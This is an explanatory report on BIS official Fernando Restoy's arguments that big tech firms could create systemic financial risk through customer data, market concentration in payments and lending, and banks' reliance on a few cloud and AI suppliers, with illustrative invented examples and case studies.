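# Fernando Restoy on data, market concentration and systemic risk from big tech firms in finance

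## Who Fernando Restoy is and what he says about big tech firms

Fernando Restoy is a Spanish economist and central banker who chairs the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. Central banks own the BIS and use it as a bank, a meeting place and a research centre. In 2019 Restoy began asking in public whether large technology companies could endanger the financial system without becoming banks. By 2022 he and colleagues were arguing that they could. He points to the customer data these companies hold, their tendency to dominate the markets they enter, and the cloud computing and other technology services that banks rent from them.

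A big tech, in this debate, is a large technology company, such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Ant Group or Tencent, whose main business lies outside finance but which also offers financial services or supplies technology to banks. Apple, for example, makes its living from phones and computers, and has also launched a credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure disrupts the financial system as a whole and harms the wider economy. Suppose a company that handles half of a country's everyday payments goes down for a week: shops that did nothing wrong fall behind on wages and loan instalments, and their banks start to take losses. (Size alone doesn't make a firm systemic. A large company can go bankrupt and hurt few people besides its owners and creditors, if not much else depends on it.)

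### A career in bank supervision

Restoy studied at the London School of Economics and earned a doctorate at Harvard, according to his official biography, the BIS's *Fernando Restoy*. He joined the Bank of Spain in 1991 and spent two years in the mid-1990s at the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank (ECB). From 2008 to 2012 he was vice chair of Spain's securities regulator. He became deputy governor of the Bank of Spain in 2012, during the Spanish banking crisis, and until 2015 he also chaired the authority that dealt with the country's failing banks. From 2014 to 2016 he sat on the board that supervises the euro area's largest banks. He took over the FSI on 1 January 2017 from Josef Tošovský, who had run it since 2000, as WatersTechnology's *Financial Stability Institute Names New Chair* reported.

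The Spanish crisis influenced his thinking. In *Overseeing banks' governance*, a speech he gave in Manila in May, Restoy (2026) traced the failure of several Spanish savings banks to poor risk management, executives without the right expertise, and close ties to local and regional politicians. He concluded that no feasible amount of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors suffer, can make up for bad management. By his calculation, a fall of only 5% in the value of a bank's assets would use up the minimum that international rules require of the highest-quality kind of capital. The speech was about banks, not technology companies, but in his work on big techs several years earlier he had expressed the same doubt that capital is a good remedy for problems that begin in the way a firm runs its business.

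Restoy still chairs the FSI. He spoke in that role at a conference in Paris on 1 September 2026 about how Europe deals with failing banks (Restoy 2026, *The quest for a more efficient bank resolution regime*).

### What the Financial Stability Institute can and cannot do

The BIS created the FSI in 1998. According to the BIS's *About the FSI*, the institute's mandate is to help supervisors around the world strengthen their financial systems, mainly by supporting them as they put international standards into practice. Supervisors are the officials and authorities that check that banks and insurers are sound and follow the rules. In Central Banking's interview *Fernando Restoy on supervision, geopolitical risks and the rise of non-banks*, Restoy said that training was the institute's main business when he arrived and that policy work had been the major innovation since then. The institute's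 policy papers compare how authorities in different countries handle the same problem. According to the Financial Stability Institute's *2025 in review*, it published 14 policy papers that year, organised 34 events with about 2,900 participants, and trained nearly 2,000 officials through online courses.

None of this gives Restoy the power to make rules, order a firm such as Amazon to do anything, or require a supervisor to act on it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a separate body that also meets at the BIS, sets international standards for banks, and national or European lawmakers and regulators turn those standards into binding rules.

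Restoy has an audience among senior central bankers and supervisors. In 2026 the institute's advisory board included the governor of the People's Bank of China, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, the head of banking supervision at the ECB and the chair of the Basel Committee. He influences policy through persuasion, by offering a diagnosis and a design that people with the powers he lacks may take up or ignore.

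His speeches end with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member institutions, so they are also not statements of BIS policy. The FSI's occasional papers open with a similar note about their authors' views.

### Rules for activities and rules for entities

Much of Restoy's argument depends on a distinction between two ways of writing a financial rule. Three of his BIS colleagues, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), give the clearest account in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, where they sort rules by what they constrain. They thank Restoy for discussions on the topic.

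An activity-based rule applies to everyone who performs a given activity. For example, an operating standard for payment services is activity-based if it applies regardless of what else the provider does, so a bank, a start-up and a big tech would all have to meet it.

An entity-based rule applies to a type of firm or group because of the combination of activities it carries out. The standard example is the minimum capital requirement for banks, which bases the amount of capital a bank must have on the riskiness of its loans and other assets. This requirement makes sense only for a firm that both raises money and lends it out, and it covers the two activities together.

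Borio and colleagues hold that neither rules for activities nor rules for firms are better in general. A rule for an activity is enough when the danger is that the activity breaks down and authorities can make it safe without looking at the rest of the firm. They need a rule for the firm when the way its activities combine could cause it to fail. Banks clearly pose this second danger, and Restoy asked whether big techs do too.

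### An open question in 2019

Restoy (2019) gave the speech *Regulating fintech* in Washington on 16 October 2019, to a meeting of bank supervisors and bankers from the Americas. He began with the prevailing view among regulators that new technology did not, for the time being, pose any major risk to financial stability by itself. They held this view partly because the new businesses rarely did what makes banks fragile, which is to take money that customers can withdraw at any time and put it into loans that may not be repaid. The riskier inventions, such as cryptoassets, also had few users.

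But Restoy also said it "remains to be seen" whether big techs could create new forms of systemic risk, and whether current regulation would contain them. He thought some new sources of systemic risk, such as a major cyber incident, would probably require new tools, because capital or liquidity requirements "can hardly be the most effective response". (Liquidity requirements make a bank hold cash, or assets it can quickly sell for cash, so that it can pay people who want their money back.) If an attacker freezes a payment system or corrupts its records, capital will help pay for the damage and cash may calm depositors, but neither gets the system running again.

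He was just as undecided about competition. Technology might bring more firms and more variety into finance, as people often assumed, or it might leave a handful of big techs dominant. He described how the first outcome could lead to the second. More efficient newcomers could beat the old firms, and then network effects (the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it) could leave only a few of the newcomers, unless governments stepped in. He said that it was "still far from clear" which way things would go, and that deciding on reforms would take much more analysis and evidence.

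Restoy objected to the slogan "same activity, same regulation", which banks and some regulators liked, because the same activity can carry different risks depending on who performs it. He compared lending by a closed-end investment fund, whose investors cannot demand their money back from the fund, with lending by a bank, whose depositors can. He added that a big tech might sell goods online, process payments, lend and manage savings at once, and that the risks of these businesses could interact in destabilising ways. A rule that covers only payments, or only lending, does not address that interaction. He therefore wanted activity-based rules to complement entity-based ones, and he told financial authorities to coordinate with competition and data protection authorities.

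Restoy said it was "easily conceivable" that big techs could generate systemic risk in this way, and his conclusions about regulation were conditional on that proving true.

### Three channels in 2022

Restoy's position became less conditional over the next three years. In February 2021, he wrote in *Fintech regulation* (Restoy 2021) that there was "a strong case for relying more, and not less, on entity-based rules", and named competition and operational resilience as areas where big techs needed rules of their own. Operational resilience is the ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, when something breaks. He contrasted his view with what "industry and other observers often claim", in a passage quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers.

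Later that year he wrote a short paper with Agustín Carstens, then general manager of the BIS, and two other BIS economists. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) listed the concentration of market power and the governance of data alongside older concerns about financial losses, consumer protection and breakdowns. Carstens's involvement took the subject well beyond Restoy's speeches, though the paper was a research bulletin and was not binding.

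The fullest statement followed in October 2022 in *Big tech regulation*, which Restoy wrote with Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and Amelie Monteil. He had given a presentation with the same title to European bank supervisors that July, on his own. The paper names three channels through which big techs could threaten financial stability.

- **Financial services sold directly to the public.** Big tech groups offer payments, loans, insurance and other services through subsidiaries, often in a joint venture with a bank, and in such ventures a supervisor may struggle to see who is responsible for what. The subsidiaries tend to share data and technical systems with the rest of the group, so a fault that starts in the commercial part can reach the financial part. The authors also consider a case that had not yet happened: a big tech issues a widely used stablecoin (a digital token with a promised fixed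 value), people stop believing the promise, and the loss of trust spreads.

- **Technology services sold to banks.** A bank that depends on an outside supplier, above all for cloud computing, is exposed to that supplier's outages and security failures. Because a small number of big techs supply many banks, one such failure could hit a large part of the banking system at the same moment.

- **Concentration in both markets.** More services attract more users, more users generate more data, and the data help the company to add further services; the BIS calls this cycle the data-network-activities loop. It lets a big tech become dominant quickly. When very few firms serve the public, or very few supply the banks, the whole system becomes more vulnerable to trouble at any one of them.

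Concentration differs from the other two channels because it determines how far damage spreads, while an outage or a loss of trust starts the damage, for example in a payment service or a data centre. The account of technology services partly recognises this, since it already relies heavily on the small number of suppliers. The overlap doesn't weaken the argument, but it makes the case for systemic risk depend heavily on market structure. If many firms competed to sell payments to the public and cloud services to banks, and customers could switch between them in an afternoon, the other two channels would look much less alarming.

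In Washington in 2019, Restoy had questioned capital and liquidity requirements as an answer to cyber incidents. Ehrentraud and colleagues, Restoy among them, extend that doubt to the risks specific to big techs in general. They write that such tools may not be effective because most of those risks have little to do with whether the company is financially sound. The risks come from its business model, from the way the parts of the group depend on each other and on outsiders, and from its conduct. This seems right as far as it goes, since a big tech with enormous profits and no debt can still suffer an outage, misuse data or squeeze out its rivals. This reasoning leads Restoy and his co-authors to propose rules for the group as a whole, mostly about how it organises and runs itself.

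The paper shows that big techs had won a relevant share of digital payments and, in some places, especially in Asia, a significant share of lending and wealth management. It infers the danger to financial stability from the way the business works. Its account of the three channels includes no case of a big tech setting off a financial crisis, and no estimate of how probable one is or what it would cost. It says that big techs "could pose a threat to financial stability in some situations", which is a stronger claim than Restoy was willing to make in 2019 but well short of a forecast.

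### What he has said since

Restoy's fullest statements on big techs date from 2019 to 2023. The last items on the subject in his BIS biography are two videos from early 2023, of a discussion about how to oversee big techs and a keynote speech that dealt partly with technological innovation. The Financial Stability Institute lists eleven speeches by Restoy, its chair, in 2025, and none has big tech or AI in its title. Most are about bank failures, capital, liquidity and the competitiveness of European banking. Other institute staff did speak at two outside events on big techs that year.

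AI is a partial exception. In September 2025 Restoy and three co-authors published a paper on AI explainability, about how supervisors should treat models whose results a bank cannot fully explain. It concerns how a bank controls the models it uses, not whether too many banks buy them from the same few companies. The 2022 paper came out weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and was written with cloud computing, data analysis and credit scoring in mind. Applying its reasoning to the suppliers of today's AI models therefore extends it.

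In 2026 Restoy has touched on technology only in passing. At a public conversation in Madrid on 20 February, he named technological disruption as one of three major risks facing banks and finance, along with the growth of non-bank lenders and funds and the spread of crypto, according to a press release from the host, a Spanish banking institute (IEBF (2026)). The release's only quotation from him on these risks is about dollar stablecoins in emerging economies. The general manager of the BIS, rather than Restoy, gave its speech *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* in Mumbai that September (Hernández de Cos (2026)).

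## How customer data can lead to dominance in payments and lending

Big techs have moved further into finance in China than anywhere else, through two groups. Ant Group runs Alipay, which began as the payment service for Alibaba's online shops. Tencent added WeChat Pay to its messaging app, WeChat, in 2013. Restoy's colleagues use these two groups to show how fast a technology company can take over a financial market.

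### The loop, step by step

*Big tech in finance* (2019), a chapter of the BIS's annual economic report, named the data-network-activities loop. The loop starts with a problem in online shopping, where buyers don't want to pay before the goods arrive and sellers don't want to ship them until they are sure of being paid. Alipay solved this by guaranteeing payment on delivery, so people shopped more.

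Each payment also leaves a record of who paid whom, and a merchant's records together form a sales history. MYbank, an online bank in which Ant held 30% in 2022, analyses these payments to check whether a shopkeeper keeps personal and business money separate, a basic sign of a well-run business. Ant claims to use more than 1,000 data series on a typical loan applicant.

The company can then use the data to offer something new. Alipay customers often leave money in their accounts, so Ant offered them Yu'ebao, a money market fund (one that invests in very short-term, low-risk debt). By studying when customers tend to withdraw, a big tech firm can let them take money out almost at once. Within five years Yu'ebao was the largest money market fund in the world, with around 350 million customers and over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

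New services bring in more users, and network effects attract still more, because shoppers want an app that many shops accept and shops want to accept one that many shoppers use. The new users generate more data, and the loop repeats. Tencent entered this loop as a messaging company, so it learned who its users know and what they like. The BIS considers this kind of data useful mainly for marketing and pricing financial products, while sales data from online shops are better for assessing loans.

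Large banks also have millions of customers, but they can't do the same. Most countries require banks to stay out of commerce, so they see little more than money moving between accounts. Their older computer systems are also hard to connect to other services. Buying the missing data probably wouldn't help, because a fact about a customer is worth more to a company that already has many other facts to combine it with. The BIS expects big techs to outbid everyone else for that reason.

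Payments are the exception, because network effects can close off a payment market even with no big tech involved. In Peru, according to *Tech Meets Finance* (2025), the wallets Yape and Plin built closed networks much like those of Alipay and WeChat Pay, and the government had to intervene to connect them. Yape belongs to Peru's largest bank. But the banks lack the shopping and messaging data that would help them turn a popular wallet into a source of better loans.

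### How a small lead grows: an invented example

Suppose two payment apps, A and B, share 10 million customers. A has 5.2 million of them and so collects slightly more data, which it uses to approve loans faster. Each year some of B's customers notice and switch, and the number who switch is a quarter of A's lead. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Customers of A | Customers of B | Switching to A in the next year |
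|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.20 million | 4.80 million | 100,000 |
| After 2 years | 5.45 million | 4.55 million | 225,000 |
| After 4 years | 6.01 million | 3.99 million | 506,000 |
| After 6 years | 7.28 million | 2.72 million | 1,139,000 |
| After 7 years | 8.42 million | 1.58 million | everyone left |

The market looks competitive for the first few years, and then competition collapses quickly. A new rule that made it easier to leave A would therefore have much more effect if it came early. If 100,000 customers a year went back to B from the start, the split would stay at 5.2 to 4.8 million indefinitely. The same rule introduced after year four would only cut A's gain in the following year from 506,000 to 406,000.

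The example assumes that additional data never become less useful and that nobody uses both apps. If the benefit of more data shrinks as data accumulate, A's lead stops growing before A has the whole market. People can also keep two payment apps on one phone, which may partly explain why China ended up with two dominant services rather than one.

### How large the Chinese platforms have become

In BIS Bulletin 45, published in August 2021, Carstens, Restoy and colleagues reported that two big techs handled 94% of China's mobile payments. Their data run to the end of 2019 and seem to cover only non-bank providers, so the figure is probably not a share of all phone payments in China, let alone of all payments there.

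Caixin Global's *China leads world in mobile payment uptake as Asia drives growth* (2026) reports that apps accounted for most of the value of in-store purchases in China in 2025, against 37% worldwide, and that Alipay and WeChat Pay have largely displaced cash and cards. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, counted 306 billion online payments through non-bank firms in the first quarter of 2025, worth 84.17 trillion yuan. This is about 3.4 billion payments a day, averaging 275 yuan (under $40) each. Non-bank firms handled 294.6 trillion yuan in all of 2020, according to the South China Morning Post, but the central bank changed its definition in 2023, so the two totals don't give a reliable growth rate.

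In lending, by contrast, big techs have grown fast from a small base. Carstens said in a speech in October 2021 that big tech credit had grown by 40% in 2020, to more than $700 billion worldwide. A later growth figure covers only China, where big tech lending rose by 35% in 2023, against 6% for bank credit, according to *Big Tech and its role in the financial sector*, a Bank of Spain blog post by Gamoneda, Pérez and Quesada. In 2017 the flow of new credit from all Chinese financial technology firms, including big techs, was less than 3% of the credit outstanding to households and businesses.

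The BIS attributed the small base to limited funding. A bank lends out its customers' deposits, but Chinese rules restricted opening accounts online, so MYbank and Tencent's affiliate WeBank borrowed mostly from other banks and investors. Ant also packaged loans into securities and sold them, and in 2017 its sales made up almost a third of China's market for such securities. The 94% is therefore evidence of dominance in payments but not in lending, where big techs had an information advantage but still depended on funding from banks and investors.

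### From dominance to instability

A company can dominate a market without endangering banks, so dominance alone does not establish systemic risk. Carstens and colleagues explain only part of how one could lead to the other. They worry that closed networks could split the payment system into parts that don't connect. They also want central banks to study whether big techs have become systemically important, especially those that process payments for much of the population.

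They also warn that dominant platforms might charge merchants even more than card companies do, and mention reported fees as high as 4%. So far this hasn't been the case in China, where Alipay charges merchants about 0.55%, according to CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025). High fees would in any case be a competition problem rather than a stability problem.

Ehrentraud and colleagues examine how problems can spread within a big tech group. If an error corrupts the sales records of the group's shopping business, its lending business, which uses the same records to score borrowers, starts to make bad loans. Its payment service may run on the same failing systems. A financial supervisor oversees the licensed subsidiaries but may have no legal power to demand information from the shopping business, where the error began. Ehrentraud and colleagues think it "appears impossible" for outsiders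 to understand these groups fully from what the companies disclose. In his speech *Current challenges for the banking industry*, Restoy (2023) added that sharing customer databases could expose confidential information. Cyprus Mail's *Major tech firms face new regulatory scrutiny for financial services* (2026) reported that staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since singled out the use of payment data to drive lending as a source of critical dependencies.

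Reliance on one payment service is the simplest step. When billions of small purchases a day go through two apps and few people carry cash, an outage at either app stops ordinary trade. Customers who have both apps can switch, but it isn't clear how much extra traffic the other app could handle.

Yu'ebao shows a more traditional danger, the risk of a run. About half the assets of the big techs' money market funds were bank deposits and interbank loans due within 30 days. If millions of customers had withdrawn at once, the funds would have had to pull that money out of the banks. In June 2018 the Chinese authorities capped instant withdrawals at 10,000 yuan and stopped big techs from financing these withdrawals with their own cash. From January 2019 they also required payment firms to keep all customer balances at the central bank, where the firms cannot invest or lend them.

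At the end of that year the two companies still had their 94% share. China had removed much of the financial danger without reducing their dominance, so dominance does not produce instability by itself. The remaining risk was mostly the operational risk that Restoy emphasises. A balance held at the central bank is safe, but its owner can't spend it while the app is down.

### Apple and Goldman Sachs

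The remaining step is for a big tech to partner with a bank in a way that leaves responsibility unclear. Ehrentraud and colleagues list Apple Card, the credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, among big techs' partnerships with banks. In 2023 Restoy cited the two companies' savings account as an example of growing ties between banks and big techs.

Under the contract, signed in December 2017, Goldman lent the money and investigated complaints about disputed transactions, and Apple designed the screens on which customers made those complaints. On 16 August 2019 Goldman's board heard that the system for handling disputes was "not fully ready", and the companies launched the card four days later, according to *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The CFPB found that Apple had failed to pass disputes on to Goldman, tens of thousands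 of them according to CBS News' *Apple, Goldman Sachs ordered to pay more than $89 million*. Goldman had held some customers liable for charges they said they had never authorised, without first investigating properly.

In October 2024 the CFPB fined Apple $25 million and Goldman $45 million, and ordered Goldman to pay customers another $19.8 million. According to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*, the agency ended its order against Apple in September 2025, after Apple paid.

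On 7 January 2026 Goldman Sachs (2026) announced that it would transfer the Apple Card and more than $20 billion of customers' debts to Chase, part of JPMorgan Chase, in about 24 months, and would run the programme until then. The card had attracted 12 million users but brought Goldman substantial losses. JPMorgan was among several banks that had rejected Apple's original terms as too risky, according to PPC Land's *JPMorgan Chase takes over Apple Card in $2.2 billion banking shift* (2026). In mid-November 2026 Chase was still preparing to take over.

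The case supports part of what Restoy and his co-authors say. Responsibility was clear enough on paper, but the handover between the two companies failed, and a complaint submitted through Apple's app might never reach the bank. But this was a consumer protection failure, and Goldman absorbed its losses and found a successor without any visible disturbance to the financial system. Apple Card accounts for around 2% at most of the more than $1 trillion that Americans owe on credit cards. Apple is replacing its bank and keeping the card, the app and the customers, which is roughly what one would expect if the company closest to the customer holds the bargaining advantage.

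### What borrowers and merchants gain

Restoy accepts that big techs offer customers new products and make them easier to access. Carstens says these firms have made signing up new customers cheaper and have reached people whom distance had kept out of the financial system.

The most detailed evidence in the 2019 BIS chapter comes from Mercado Libre, an online marketplace that lends to small merchants in Argentina. BIS economists compared Mercado Libre's credit ratings with the credit bureau ratings that banks rely on. Mercado Libre's ratings separated good borrowers from bad ones more finely. Expected losses ranged from 0% in its best group to 10.2% in its worst, compared with 0.7% to 2.8% across the bureau's groups. Its model also predicted defaults better than simple models built on bureau scores and borrower characteristics. As a result, it could make 30% of its loans to merchants whom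 the bureau considered high-risk, many of whom might otherwise have got no bank loan.

The comparison leaves out what a loan officer learns from knowing a borrower, and nobody had tested the model through a full economic cycle. Several years later, Gamoneda and colleagues still object that such models haven't been tested through a full cycle, and fear that the models could cut lending too sharply in a recession.

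Big techs also need less collateral, the assets a borrower pledges in case of default. When a merchant sells through the platform, the lender can deduct instalments from the sales revenue. It can also threaten to downgrade the merchant or expel it from the platform. The BIS suggests this lower need for collateral may explain why big tech lending to firms, unlike bank lending, doesn't closely follow asset prices. That could make the financial system more stable, since a fall in property prices would not automatically cut off these loans.

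But the threat of expulsion only works if the merchant has nowhere else to sell. The market power that worries Restoy helps make lending without collateral possible, so a rule that makes platforms easier to leave may also make some of these loans riskier. A lender can also use the same data to work out the highest interest rate a borrower would accept.

### Why the United States and Europe look different

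No big tech had reached a comparable position in American or European payments by 2026. IMF staff judged in July that the consequences for financial stability were still limited in most jurisdictions, and that big techs' business in finance was growing rapidly, especially in emerging and developing economies (Bains, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *BigTech in Financial Services*).

Carstens and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the absence of dominant platforms "should not be a source of comfort", because platforms can grow so fast. This is reasonable advice for a central bank deciding what to prepare for. But it's too easy as a defence of the theory, because it would treat dominance as confirming the loop and explain any lack of dominance by saying it hadn't arrived yet.

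The BIS chapter found that big techs had expanded most where payment services were poor and mobile phones common, and that their lending had grown more where financial regulation was lighter and a few banks controlled the market. In the United States, credit cards were already widespread when Amazon and eBay became large, so Apple Pay and Google Pay use the card networks. In China, few people had cards, and Alipay built its own system. The IMF's finding about emerging economies fits this pattern.

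Regulation has also stopped at least one attempt. In October 2021 Carstens said that Diem, Facebook's planned stablecoin, might soon go live and would probably spread rapidly around the world. Its backers gave up a few months later, after resistance from US regulators. We can't know whether the public would have used it.

All this also fits a more modest theory, in which big techs fill gaps that banks have left and stop when the gaps are full. But if the loop is as strong as Restoy and his colleagues think, a big tech should keep taking business from banks even after payments have become cheap and easy for everyone. The 35% growth in Chinese lending in 2023, long after Alipay and WeChat Pay had won the payment market, is some evidence of this, though lending started from such a low level that it could still be catching up.

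Apple and Google have had huge numbers of users, and their own payment services, for more than a decade, yet big tech firms do not dominate payments or lending in the West. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that enough customer data will eventually let a firm dominate any financial market. It is much weaker evidence against a conditional version, that the loop works where banks and card companies are weak and regulators are slow. If Apple or Google moved everyday payments off the card networks and onto its own network, that would be a clear sign that the loop was working against stronger competitors. Under the agreement that Chase (2026) announced in January, Apple Card stays on Mastercard's network.

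## Banks' dependence on a few cloud and AI suppliers

A bank that offers no credit cards or savings accounts jointly with a big tech may still run its payments on a big tech's computers. In an online speech to the Mexican Banking Association on 24 November 2023, Restoy said that the vast majority of financial firms already used outside cloud services, which let them rent computing power and storage over the internet. He added that a growing share used these services for work they considered critical. Three companies dominate the world market, and Restoy named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the main providers. He therefore concluded that a long outage at even one of them "could have a systemic impact".

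The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, reports in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that few rivals can afford to build data centres on the cloud companies' scale, and that customers find it expensive to move. These causes explain the cloud companies' position without the data-network-activities loop, so this argument needs less theory than the one about payment apps.

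### How much banks use the cloud

Restoy's evidence comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of Financial Services in Cloud* (2023), a survey by an industry body that promotes good security practice. Leach and Baron's *CSA Initial Survey Results and Report on Financial Services* dates the survey to late 2022. In the survey, 98% of respondents said their organisation used some form of cloud computing, up from 91% in 2020, and 59% said their organisation kept or processed regulated banking data in the cloud.

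Two further figures from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Strong Winds Behind Financial Service Adoption of Cloud* (2023) matter more for his argument. The share of respondents whose organisation had most of its critical functions in the cloud rose from 17% in 2020 to 32%, while the share whose organisation had a written plan for leaving its provider fell from 65% to 48%.

The survey is a rough guide. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) also interviewed dozens of senior security and risk officers, but its announcement doesn't give the number of questionnaire responses. The Alliance's follow-up, *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), drew 340 responses between January and March 2026, mostly through the Alliance's own network and events, and a security software company sponsored it. Only 37% of respondents worked for banks or credit unions, and a few worked for cloud providers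 or regulators. Cloud use had stayed at 98%, and 64% now kept regulated data in the public cloud.

In the newer survey, almost half of firms (48%) had changed their provider strategy in the previous year. About 12% of all respondents (25% of those that changed strategy) had reduced their reliance on a single provider, but about 15% (31% of those that changed strategy) had consolidated providers. There is therefore no clear movement away from dependence on a few suppliers. In the earlier survey, 57% had used more than one provider, but this may give less protection than it seems to, because a bank that runs its payments with one company and its staff email with another has no backup for either.

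The FSB cites a British survey of AI in finance in which the top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of reported cloud use. Unlike the earlier figures, this one measures concentration itself.

### An invented example with ten banks

Suppose a country has ten banks, and each is offline one day in 1,000. If they run separate systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten are down on a given day is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰. Even two banks would be down on the same day only about once in 60 years.

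If all ten banks instead rent from one provider, which is also offline one day in 1,000, each bank's customers get the same reliability as before, and the average number of banks offline on a given day is still 0.01. But all ten now go offline together about once every three years.

When one bank fails, its customers can usually pay with another bank's card or borrow from a relative who uses another bank. They can't do either when every bank is down, so ten banks failing together probably do more than ten times the harm of one bank failing alone.

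The usual reply is that large cloud providers are more reliable than banks' own servers. The FSB accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve their customers' cyber and operational resilience, and a small bank is unlikely to match Amazon's security staff. The table adds a provider ten times as reliable as the banks' own systems. Harm is assumed to grow with the square of the number of banks offline, so one bank offline counts as 1 and ten offline together count as 100. All totals are averages over 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

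| | Days offline, all banks added together | Days with all ten offline | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 100 | almost never | about 101 |
| One shared provider, equally reliable | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One shared provider, ten times as reliable | 10 | 1 | 100 |

On these assumptions, a shared provider has to be ten times as reliable as separate ones for the expected harm to be the same. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of banks offline, any improvement in reliability would make sharing worthwhile. If it grew faster than the square of that number, a tenfold improvement wouldn't be enough.

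So the reply is a good answer to an individual bank deciding where to put its systems, and only a partial answer to an authority responsible for all ten. (The example exaggerates the danger in one respect. Large providers divide their networks into regions, and most outages affect only some services in some places.)

### Why Restoy looks to supervision rather than capital

As with the cyber incidents that Restoy discussed in 2019, capital can't end an outage at a bank's provider. It would help if managers had already listed which services depend on which supplier, practised running without a supplier, and paid for a backup. In the Mexican speech Restoy named resilience to "disruptions in the services of external providers" among the challenges that banks can meet only through good governance and risk management.

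He gave two other reasons against raising capital requirements. Banks were still absorbing the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and those rules had left less room to raise requirements without hurting lending. He therefore wanted supervisors to make more use of qualitative measures, which are instructions to change how a bank is run. These can begin as recommendations and end as binding orders with sanctions. He and three other outside experts had recently recommended the same approach to the ECB in a review of its supervision. This approach would require more staff, stronger powers and less reliance on routine checks of fixed indicators.

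This works for the part of the problem that lies inside each bank. But ten well-governed banks could each pick the most reliable provider and all end up with the same one, and no supervisor would find fault with any of them. Restoy seems to recognise this, because he also said that outside suppliers of critical services generally need specific regulation, backed by global standards.

Supervisors also have to know who depends on whom. Olano (2023), speaking for the Bank of Spain that May, said that the country's smaller banks had more than 800 unreported outsourcing arrangements that were potentially critical or important. Olano thought some suppliers had already become systemic, and warned about chains of subcontractors and little-known niche suppliers as well as famous ones.

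### What happened when shared suppliers failed

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, suffered an outage in October 2025 that lasted 15 hours and affected more than 4 million users, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 report. News coverage at the time listed Lloyds Bank and Bank of Scotland in Britain, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the broker Robinhood among the services that customers had trouble using. (The Alliance ties those four names to a Google Cloud failure in June 2025 instead, which looks like a mix-up.)

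The outage supports the first half of Restoy's claim. A single fault interrupted a high-street bank, a broker and a crypto exchange on the same day, though they have little else in common. The second half, about systemic impact, remains untested. No bank failed and no run followed. People who couldn't log in on Monday morning could generally do so by Tuesday, and a delay of that length rarely makes anyone miss a wage payment or default on a loan. The Alliance cites a count of more than 100 outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google combined in the year to August 2025, and the financial system absorbed all of them. This is decent evidence that the system can cope with short interruptions, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with the prolonged outage Restoy described, which hasn't happened.

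Another costly failure started outside the three companies Restoy focuses on. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft Windows computers. The Alliance reports an estimate that the banking industry lost $1.15 billion. CrowdStrike is well known to security specialists, but it doesn't rent out storage or computing power, so it would not have appeared on a list of banks' cloud providers. Olano's concern about less obvious suppliers therefore looks justified, and Restoy's focus looks a little narrow.

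### What the explainability paper says about bought-in AI

In 2023 Restoy said it was "still too early" to specify AI's practical scope. Banks were using it to sort customers, assess risks and detect fraud, and he expected large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to have further profound effects.

Restoy returned to the subject in 2025 as a co-author of *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI explainability. The paper notes that supervisors generally expect a bank to have someone independent of a model's developers check that it is sound. But an outside supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works or what data it was trained on. Banks can seldom avoid this by building their own large language models, because they lack the money and computing power. In a British survey cited in the paper, half of the firms said they only partly understood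 the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

Regulators disagree about how to respond. American guidance lets a bank rely more on testing a bought model from the outside, by changing the inputs to see how the results change and by comparing the model with others. Japanese guidance accepts validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires a bank to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every large language model on the market.

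Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would prefer to let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if the model clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. For important uses, they say, the bank should be ready to stop using the model as soon as it finds a serious flaw.

That last safeguard is sensible for one bank but harder to use when many banks need it together. A bank can drop a model quickly only if it has a replacement. If ten banks use the same model and learn of a flaw in it at the same time, all ten have to switch at once, perhaps to the same alternative. The authors note that unexplained models could add to systemic risk, but they don't pursue this problem.

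### The AI supply chain

The FSB went further on concentration in its October 2025 report, which divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. Banks rarely buy chips themselves, but they depend on the chip makers through the cloud. Companies increasingly work in several layers, and one company may sell a bank both a model and the computers it runs on, at prices that discourage mixing suppliers. The bank could then lose both in a single failure.

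British figures in the report suggest that dependence is growing. Third parties supplied 33% of the AI uses that financial firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. But firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material, and the FSB found that they had so far made limited use of generative AI in critical work. It also pointed to open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on its own machines, as a way to avoid this dependence.

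The reassurance about limited use may not last long. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey, 62% of respondents said their organisation had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Customer service and fraud detection were among the leading uses. In the same survey, 20% knew of a security incident involving AI, and 21% weren't sure whether their organisation had had one.

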